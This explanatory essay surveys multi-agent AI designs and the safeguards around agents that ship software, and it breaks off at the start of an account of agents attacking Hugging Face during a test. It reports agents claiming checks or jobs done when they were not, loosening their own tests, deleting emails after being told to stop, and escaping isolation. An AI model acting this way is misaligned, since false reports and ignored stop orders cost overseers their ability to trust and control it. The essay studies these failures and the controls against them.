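Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argues against teams of agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker for the moving background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two faulty parts.

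Sending both workers the original request would help, but Yan thinks it isn't enough. In a real product, the user has usually explained the task over several messages, and the orchestrator has looked things up before dividing the work. Yan therefore recommends giving each agent the full traces of the agents before it.

Even then, the bird and the background can end up in clashing visual styles, because the workers run at the same time and can't see each other's work. Yan's rule is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions give bad results. Here each worker has to pick a style, and neither choice is wrong on its own, so someone reading the traces might not find an agent at fault.

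Yan prefers a single agent that does everything in one continuous context. For very long jobs, another model compresses the history into key events and decisions. That brings back the risk that a summary leaves out an instruction, and Yan admits the compression is hard to get right.

The game is an invented example and Yan offers no measurements, but he does give one case from practice. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often misread the description because of slight ambiguities, so a single model now usually does both.

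### A research team that mostly reads

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents to search in parallel and combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so the improvement could have been from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. For one question, the agents had to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

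Anthropic's agent teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about four times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The team's 90.2% advantage therefore doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent that used the same number of tokens.

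Agents in early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted each other with updates. The lead agent also gave vague assignments. When it told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic changed the lead agent's instructions so that every assignment included an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how many agents to use, such as one agent making three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact.

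Two agents that run the same search waste money, but they don't damage each other's work. Anthropic wrote that most coding is harder to divide among agents than research, so it disagreed with Cognition less than the titles of their posts suggest. Yan later observed that both companies first found multiple agents useful for tasks in which the extra agents only read information.

### Pairs of coding agents

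*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measures what happens when two agents write code at the same time. It contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents implement different features. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the project, though it can message the other at any time. A program then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features.

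Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Stanford HAI's figure of a loss of nearly half probably comes from this study.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent added another feature that had to work, some of that fall would be expected. A 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The observed rates are lower, so coordination probably got harder too.

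Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits but made no significant difference to the success rate. In one run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Their changes merged, but the task failed. Yan's two workers could likewise agree on how to divide the work and still draw in different styles.

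The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plans, but the other didn't take that work into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

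The benchmark deliberately uses features that overlap, and neither agent has the authority to settle a disagreement. A sensible orchestrator would often give both features to one worker. The results are therefore good evidence for Yan's warning about parallel decisions, but they don't show that programming jobs should never be divided. The tested models also date from 2025.

### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

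Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how Cursor's engineers tested whether many agents could finish a project that normally takes people months. At first, every agent had the same role. Each used a shared file to check what the others were doing and claim a task. To update the file, an agent had to take a lock, which kept the others out until the agent released the lock.

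Cursor's agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. More prompting didn't help. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it.

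That was simpler and more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents all avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Work continued for long periods without progress.

Cursor responded by giving agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh so that agents wouldn't drift or develop tunnel vision. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems.

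Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before work entered the project. The integrator became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to send their work through it, so Cursor removed it and left the workers to resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, published a month later, describes several attempts at the design. In one version, a lead agent planned, started workers, reviewed code, merged results and decided when the job was done. The agent stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin attributes these failures to giving it too many duties at once, which fits the experiments in which models dropped instructions as the list grew. In the final version, planners write no code, and each worker returns one written handoff that includes its concerns and any departures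 from the plan. By then, Cursor had also dropped the judge.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. When it had required this, a single typo could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Once Cursor allowed some errors, other agents soon fixed them, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady rather than compounding. Lin still recommends a final cleanup before release.

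Cursor's main demonstration was a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code for it in about a week. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) noted that the project was failing its automatic checks at first and had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, he built the browser and found that it displayed pages mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), a Cursor engineer said he wasn't ready to replace Chrome with it.

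Some of the flaws came from the instructions. Agents told to implement the web's specifications spent time on obscure features. They also used outside code, although they were supposed to build the browser from scratch, until the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic has also tried having agents write code in parallel. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 without an orchestrator. Over two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor.

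Carlini's agents used locks successfully. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control tool Git forced the second to choose another. Cursor's agents had all competed for a single file, while Carlini's only had to avoid each other's tasks. The models also differed, so the design may not fully explain the different results.

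The agents could easily divide the work while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. They could no longer do this when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because getting it to compile and run was a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

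Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler hadn't triggered the bug. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Finding pairs of files that failed only in combination required another technique.

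The compiler uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces is slower than code from GCC with all optimisations off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*.

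Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He warns that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

### One writer and a reviewer with a fresh context

Cognition's main reservation about such projects is this dependence on tests. Yan (2026) points out in *Multi-Agents* that the browser and the compiler both had a simple, checkable definition of success, which most real software lacks. He now accepts teams of agents, but mainly those in which one agent writes and the others advise it or check its work.

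Cognition's best example is an agent that reviews the code Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes), and about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Yan reports that the reviewer works best when it starts without any of the coding agent's context, which after hours of work is full of files, commands and failed attempts. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs.

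The explanation is plausible, given how much long contexts hurt models in other experiments. But Cognition gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs, and none for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context. Yan also expects the two agents to share few errors from their training because training is now good. That is optimistic, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

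The reviewer doesn't see the user's request, so it can question an insecure design that the user asked for, but it can't tell when working code does something other than what the user asked for. Devin has the request, so it decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. This helps prevent endless rounds of review and unrequested changes, but it leaves Devin to check its own work for ignored instructions.

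Yan also describes a small, fast model that could consult a larger one when it was stuck. The small model wasn't good enough at recognising when to send a query or what to include in it. The arrangement worked better between two leading models, which could each hand over tasks the other did better.

Cognition's products don't follow the single-writer rule strictly. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), which Cognition published a month before Yan's revision, describes a coordinator that splits a large job among several Devins, so that each part in effect has one writer. The Devins write code in parallel, each on its own virtual machine, while the coordinator monitors them and resolves conflicts.

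These teams still communicate badly. Yan reports that manager agents give overly detailed orders without knowing the code well enough, and assume their workers can see what they see. A worker that discovers something the others need doesn't pass it on by default, which Yan attributes to models not having been trained in settings where this was necessary. OpenAI has trained much larger groups of agents to cooperate. When Cognition let Devins message each other freely, the result was chaotic, according to *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's interview with Yan.

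### Cursor's second swarm

Cursor continued to have agents write in parallel. In July 2026 it had both its old and new systems rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. As Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, the agents had no internet access and no SQLite code or tests. Cursor graded their work with millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

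After four hours, the new system had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests with four combinations of models, and all four combinations later reached 100%. The old system had passed between 11% and 77%. The contrast is clearest between the two runs with Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old system's run after about two hours, while the new system's figures cover the full four hours.

| Grok 4.5 run | Old system | New system |
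|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old system had three packages for SQL, the database query language, because planners had unknowingly built the same component in different ways, much as Yan's workers chose different styles. In the new system, planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks.

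Cursor also changed how it handles conflicts. In January it left them to the workers, but it now says that workers usually overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only when changes collide, so other work doesn't have to wait for it.

Cursor has work reviewed by several agents with access to different information. One may read a worker's full trace, another only its output and another only the code, and some run on different models. Each reviewer misses some problems, but they share fewer blind spots than identical reviewers would. Lin suspects this helped sustain quality but doesn't measure its effect.

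This comparison is better evidence about organisation than the browser was, because the models and the time limit were the same for both systems. The choice of models made a difference of up to 66 percentage points under the old system and 12 under the new one, though the paused run may account for the old system's lowest score. But Cursor changed many things at once and reports one run for each combination, so the results don't show which change helped most.

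The models and their training still mattered. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol but replaced it with GPT-5.5 because Sol reacted strongly to literal and emphasised wording and fell into runaway loops. Agents also avoided changing core code even when it needed changing, so Cursor had to give them explicit permission to break things. Lin thinks they had learned this habit from working alongside people.

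*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) reports that many readers believed AI had successfully rewritten SQLite. The tests compare the answers to queries, so a perfect score doesn't show, for example, that the database would survive a power failure. Cursor hadn't examined in depth the code it published.

### Reading together and writing together

Cognition and Anthropic both say that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Cursor's failures fit this, since most began when agents changed the same files or made conflicting decisions about the same question. Google also compared single agents with teams and found that teams brought the largest gain in financial analysis, where agents could gather information separately.

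The companies differ on how many agents should write code. Cognition wants one writer, or a manager with workers kept well apart, and considers free negotiation among many agents mostly a distraction. Cursor lets hundreds of agents write and relies on planning, repair and review to keep their work consistent. Anthropic is in between. Its 2026 guide to coordination explains that in Claude Code the main agent does the writing and sends subagents to search. The guide recommends parallel writers for independent parts, such as separate services in a migration, but warns that they may still make incompatible changes to anything they share.

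Their projects explain part of the difference. Cursor's database and Anthropic's compiler had large test suites for checking whether the parts worked together. Cognition's customers often want changes to existing software, where quality also depends on judgement. Cognition tried building products internally with agents that merged their own work without review. In the interview, Yan said this lasted about two weeks. By then one button existed in ten places with slight variations, so even changing its colour was difficult.

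Agents writing in parallel have also produced working software. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 instances of Claude wrote more than a million lines in 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to another programming language. The job was mostly translation, so many of the decisions that Yan worries about had already been made in the existing program.

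None of these accounts compares a large team with a single agent on the same big project with the same token budget. Cognition says that a single Devin, left running on its own, rebuilt a Windows-like operating system, but the company never published the demonstration.

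## Safeguards in systems that ship software automatically

Some companies now use agents for every step from bug report to release. The agents start on a schedule, look for a job that is ready, do it and stop. Mistakes are more serious in such a system, because an agent that can release code or send money may affect outsiders before anyone reads its trace.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. A planner writes plans, a builder writes the code, a reviewer checks it and a release controller puts it into a test environment. A fifth agent updates the records after a person has released the change to customers. The agents read and write records on GitHub, which hosts the company's code, instead of messaging each other. Each agent rebuilds its context from those records every time it runs.

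The system is a response to six failures that kept recurring in long software jobs. Pang and colleagues don't report how often each occurred.

| Failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Stale context: the plan or code changes after someone has approved it | An approval covers one exact version |
| Widening authority: an agent treats a broad goal as permission to do more | Narrow permissions, enforced by software outside the model |
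| Self-declared completion: the agent that did the work also declares success | Evidence from the running software |
| Duplicate effects: a restarted job repeats a release or a payment | Time-limited claims on tasks, and operations that are safe to repeat |
| Shared premise: the reviewer repeats the builder's mistake | Review based on the original plan and the code |
| Lost conversations: a summary or restart removes what agents agreed | Durable records outside any agent's context |

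### One change from request to release

MewDesign's system requires an exact approval phrase before its builder can start work on a plan. One morning, the planner saved version 1 of a plan at 05:17. The system rejected a reply at 05:59 because it contained other text besides the phrase. An exact reply arrived at 08:03, and the builder started work in its own copy of the code. The builder may not go beyond the plan or merge its work into the release branches.

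The reviewer itself compared the code with the plan and the test results, then recorded its findings at 11:40. At 12:42 the release controller locked the release to one commit, a saved version of the code with its own identifier. After approval for that commit arrived at 13:52, the controller merged the code and deployed it to the test environment.

By 14:16 the controller had recorded evidence that the intended version was running without restarts and answering requests, and that two tests of the deployed product had passed. MewDesign requires this evidence because a deployment service once accepted a request before the running software had changed. The whole process took 8 hours and 59 minutes, including almost four hours for the two approvals.

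At 14:59 further review led to a new commit, which cancelled the approval, the lock and the test evidence, so no agent had to judge whether the new version was close enough to the approved one. About an hour later the reviewer found that the automatic tests still referred to an earlier state of the code and stopped the change.

Each approval also works only once. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the risk of reuse by rewinding an agent to the moment after it had received permission to delete one customer's data. The agent held the permission again, with no memory of having used it, and could apply it to a different customer. A server that checked only the permission's signature accepted both attempts at reuse, while a server that kept a list of used permissions rejected them.

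MewDesign's records are encouraging but limited. In the three days audited, five changes reached the locking stage. Three went on to a verified test release and two stopped. There was no comparison system, and the main designer did the audit. The agents also post through a person's GitHub account. If that account's approvals count, an agent could in principle approve its own work.

### Permissions, task claims and proof of completion

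Software enforces only some of the builder's limits. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that some prohibitions exist only as written instructions, which an agent can break. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that the damage an agent can do depends on what its credentials can reach, regardless of what its prompt forbids. The PocketOS deletion, made with a token with overly broad permissions, is an example.

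Jarmak recommends giving agents broad permission to read but very little permission to write. An agent diagnosing a failed release could see the logs and settings, but it would need a separate, short-lived permission to restore one named service to one named version. Developers should test that the permitted action works and that related destructive actions fail. Engineers at the security company Socket found that listing an agent's allowed tools did not by itself enforce its GitHub permissions.

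A task claim, or lock, prevents two agents from doing the same job. Cursor's agents sometimes failed to release their locks. A time limit solves that problem by letting another agent take over when a claim expires, but it doesn't stop the first agent, which may only have been slow. For example, agent A could claim an invoice repair and stall, then resume after agent B has taken over and overwrite B's work.

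Numbering the claims prevents two agents from writing at the same time. If agent A holds claim 1 and agent B then takes claim 2, the repository rejects A's changes because they carry a number lower than the current one. MewDesign's claims are weaker because they are only records on GitHub that the agents are supposed to respect, so two agents could still write at the same time.

A replacement agent also needs accurate information about what its predecessor finished. Jarmak recounts a report of an agent that resumed a failed job and found a nearly complete checklist and a folder with no unsaved edits. It ticked the remaining items and declared the job done, but neither agent had changed any code. Comparing the first and last versions of the code would have exposed this.

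### When a retry pays twice

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a simple example of an agent repeating an action that had already succeeded. The agent has to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, goes through, but the payment service returns an error. In one run, the agent checks its past payments, finds the $200 and pays the other seven. In another, it pays Alex again, which empties the account, so it has to charge the last payment to the user's card. The task's automatic grader misses the mistake because it checks only who received money and whether each payment was $200.

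Checking whether a timed-out payment went through before retrying it helps, but doesn't always prevent a double payment. The request may have been lost, it may have succeeded without the reply getting through, or the service may still be processing it. If the agent checks during processing, it finds no payment and pays again, and both payments go through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs. Six leading models were told to perform every action exactly once. They repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded but no reply had arrived, and in 56% of runs when the service was still processing the request. Across the study, agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

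Better reasoning can't remove this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within a time T when its request is lost. It must then resend the request before T. If the original is merely delayed for longer than T, the agent sees the same evidence and also resends, so the request takes effect twice. Waiting before resending helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

An idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, solves the problem at the service. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if the key arrives again. Li compared keys with waiting. The table shows how often agents performed every action exactly once when a request was delayed, and the average simulated time per task.

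| Policy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay between 40 seconds and 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% (2.9 minutes) | 34% (2.8 minutes) |
| Wait 5 minutes before checking | 99% (6.2 minutes) | 67% (6.1 minutes) |
| Wait 1 hour before checking | not tested | 84% (49.9 minutes) |
| Software attaches keys | 93% (1.5 minutes) | 94% (1.5 minutes) |

Across a wider set of faults, offering keys on every operation that needed one cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The tasks and faults were the same with and without keys, so this is strong evidence that the keys caused the drop, although the services were simulated.

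Keys work only if a retry carries the same key as the original request. An ordinary program can resend a stored copy of its request, but an agent restored to an earlier point writes the request again and may choose a new reference number as its key. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a $500 bank transfer. The transfer succeeded, a later step crashed, and the software restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent then made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the request as new and the recipient got $1,000. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

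Calculating the key from the request doesn't fully solve this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and a time window. If the agent first writes "invoice 118" and then "payment for invoice 118", the key changes because the content is different. A replacement agent, or a retry in the next time window, would also produce a new key.

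It is safer for the harness to assign a key to the step itself, save it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry. In Li's tests, none of the 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. Agents changed the key in two other cases, and both produced duplicates. The key must not be too broad, because one key per customer would block a second, legitimate payment to the same person.

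When a service doesn't accept keys, the agent may have to stop and ask. Jarmak demonstrated this by killing a program after it requested a merge but before it recorded the result. The unprotected version requested the merge again and reported success. The protected version made only one request, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. Asking also has a downside, and *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a model that never resolves anything would score well on a test that counts only duplicates.

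### What two software factories delivered

In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) describe two systems at Socket. The larger one maintains a command-line program that applies security patches. About thirty scheduled agents look for bugs, file issues, write fixes, and review and merge them. The agents coordinate through GitHub, without an orchestrator.

During the rollout, merged changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35. Within 15 days, the system had closed 450 of 704 new issues as fixed. On one sampled day, the agents cost about $17 per merged change, not counting automatic tests or people's time. But agents had filed 95% of the issues, so the number of merges partly reflects how much work the system found. The agents' instructions changed 16 times during the study, which had no comparison group.

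At least 25 of the 450 fixes (5.6%) were wrong or incomplete. Most of the reports came from other agents hunting for bugs, and 22 of the 25 errors were found within a day of the merge. A typical fix waited 3.9 days for the next release, which gave the team time to correct 14 of the errors before users received them, but seven reached users uncorrected. The slow release schedule therefore also worked as a safeguard, and daily releases might have delivered more of these errors.

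Testing capacity and GitHub's own reliability were the main bottlenecks. Socket added a merge queue, which holds each change until it passes the required tests. The queue rejected 29 failing changes from agents and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes. Human review seemed to scale less well. One reviewer approved 502 changes, about 33 a day, without requesting any corrections. The changes may have been good, but it seems unlikely that the reviewer read each one carefully.

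The agents also changed the tests used to check their work. They wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic testing setup, and seven of their changes loosened the checks. People reviewed these changes, and Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of deliberate cheating. Jarmak's own review system reads its rules from the existing main version of the code, so a proposed change can't weaken the rules used to review it. A change to the rules still needs careful review.

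Socket's second factory repairs the software that tests security patches. Its 21 merged fixes cost $869, or about $41 each, and resolved 21 of 134 types of defect. People changed seven of the fixes. When the team replayed 14 of the fixes, three defects came back.

### Controls proposed for the Australian government

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer to prevent overload in organisations that control all their agents. If the queue grows too long, the report recommends slowing the agents down or adding people. It also recommends planting known mistakes among the approval requests to see whether reviewers catch them. This would be a good test of Socket's 502 approvals.

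Agents should use a fixed form, not free text, to hand work to each other. In the report's example, an employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney but doesn't say where from. If the booking agent receives the request as a paragraph, it assumes the trip starts at the head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If it receives a form with the departure airport blank, it asks for the missing airport.

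Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent tends to treat another agent's request as already authorised. They recommend giving each worker less authority than the agent that assigned its task, and checking permission again before every sensitive action. Stopping an orchestrator should stop all its workers, and a time limit should end any that keep running.

Socket's design for future factories has a similar stop switch, which agents must check before every write. It would be safer for the harness to check the switch, because Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop.

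These controls cover only one organisation's agents. When a buyer's agent deals with a supplier's, neither company can inspect or stop the other's software. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared identities that link each agent to a responsible organisation, and logs that each company signs so that nobody can alter them undetected. The companies should also agree on the meaning of terms such as "authorise payment", because two agents can fill in the same form and understand it differently.

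They give the example of a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it agrees to pay more than the new limit. Checking again before the purchase would have prevented this. A step in which both agents state the terms and wait for confirmation might also have prevented it. A cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel.

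Such a delay needs careful design, because a pending payment can look like a failed one. If the agent can't see pending payments, it may send the money again.

For marketplaces with many agents, the report proposes circuit breakers that slow or pause trading when agents all start doing the same thing. On the open internet, where no shared rules exist, it advises companies to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile and to restrict what their own agents can do. The proposals draw on research and industry practice, but the report doesn't test them.

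### Evidence, cost and brittleness

Only some of these safeguards have been compared with a system that lacked them. Earlier experiments made this comparison for a goal-level check in ChatDev and for filters on messages between agents.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency keys | Controlled test: duplicates fell from 28% to 4% | Every service has to support them |
| Waiting before a retry | Controlled test: works if the longest delay is known | Up to 50 minutes per task |
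| List of used permissions | Small test: stopped reuse that otherwise succeeded | The server must store and check each use |
| Keeping agents away from live data | Controlled test: prevented the deletion in the rebuilt Replit incident | Agents must ask for access, and people may approve by reflex |
| Approval for one exact version | One observed stop, no baseline | A new approval after every change |
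| Evidence from the running software | Three releases, no baseline | Extra checks after every deployment |
| Numbered, time-limited claims | Recommended for agents | Work waits until a dead agent's claim expires |
| Fixed forms for handoffs | Recommended | Less freedom to pass on unexpected information |
| Stop switches | Recommended | Interrupted work that someone has to sort out |
| Confirmation and cooling-off periods | Recommended | Slower deals and less autonomy |

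Durable records are harder to classify. Netflix reported that failures in one of its deployment systems fell from about 4% to 0.0001% after it adopted software that records progress and resumes interrupted work. But Netflix changed several things at once, and the system didn't consist of language-model agents. Adding durable records and safe retries can also take considerable work. One of Jarmak's own systems needed 11,662 lines of code for them, including 4,665 lines of tests.

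The main objection to these safeguards is that they make systems brittle. A strict rule can stop useful work for a trivial reason. At MewDesign, a few extra words in an approval held up the builder for two hours. Safeguards can also fail together. Jarmak describes a system that put a harmless read and an irreversible action under one claim. When the read failed, the system marked the whole job as closed and stopped reporting the work still to be done. The program meant to catch such problems relied on the same records, so it reported nothing either. Separate claims would have left the job visibly unfinished.

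Jiang and Lysenko suggest that scheduled agents and a shared board may be all the coordination a software factory needs. Their larger factory supports this for small, separate repairs. However, people approved nearly all of that factory's changes, and Jiang and Lysenko treat such controls as mandatory, so their results are not an argument for removing safeguards.

According to Jarmak, software that records and resumes every step is worth considering if a crash would lose valuable work, the job waits for outside events, or the job does something irreversible. Otherwise, a timer, a simple lock and a fresh check of the current state are usually enough. One of Jarmak's own maintenance jobs runs for about 44 seconds every two hours, and in 77 runs its guard against overlapping jobs was never triggered.

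## OpenAI's groups of hundreds and thousands of agents

OpenAI has run groups of agents far larger than the thirty or so in Socket's software factory. In September 2026, about 10,000 of its agents, working simultaneously, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Two months earlier, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone.

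### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem has four variants. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. The agents proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it.

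According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in groups and could message others in the same group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had some groups look for a proof that flows stay smooth (variants A and B of the problem) and others look for a breakdown (variants C and D).

The effort began on 1 September and covered all the open Millennium Prize problems, plus some easier ones. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and switched all the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available.

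Later, the staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. A group that had received such prompts found the solution about 88 hours after the launch. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. This suggests that the agents did most of their work between messages.

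GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used OpenAI's models on related problems. Buckmaster has questioned whether their unpublished work helped the system, but OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it.

### Why a proof checker changes the arithmetic

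In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

With such a checker, a group needs only one correct attempt. If each of N independent attempts has probability p of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails, but 10,000 independent attempts include at least one correct proof more than 99.99% of the time. The wrong attempts cost money but can't enter the result. A majority vote would be useless, because only about ten of the 10,000 attempts would be right. But OpenAI's agents shared a model and built on each other's work, so their attempts weren't independent and the formula doesn't give their real odds.

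The checker has to be almost perfect for this to work. If it accepted 1% of the wrong attempts, about 100 wrong proofs would pass along with the ten right ones. Only one accepted proof in eleven would be correct, and running more agents wouldn't improve that proportion. Ordinary software tests often accept some incorrect code, and Carlini gave a similar warning about the tests for Anthropic's compiler.

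Lean can't confirm that the statement it checks is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used a related method to produce singularities, but with forces that weren't smooth enough for the prize problem. If the Lean statement had left out the smoothness condition, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of an easier result.

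OpenAI describes the Lean work as a final stage, after the agents had found their proof. Before that stage, a wrong claim could still spread within a group and waste the agents' time.

### How much the number of agents mattered

OpenAI didn't try the problem with fewer agents, because running thousands of them is expensive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

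Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. According to Understanding AI, he gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the strength of the model most of the rest. These are his informed estimates rather than measured results.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that extra agents mainly save time. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found exceptions on certain benchmarks, where teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time, and only a team finished one of the tasks.

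Ord has estimated how much speed is lost to duplicated work and coordination. In the formula economists use for human teams, N workers progress N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if no speed is lost. Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. If that held for 10,000 agents, they would work about 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would need between one and six years to do what they did in 88 hours. The estimate comes from a different model, though, and may not hold for groups this large.

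### What the agents in the July test were asked to do

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Each agent had to break into a given program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, but intended to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents.

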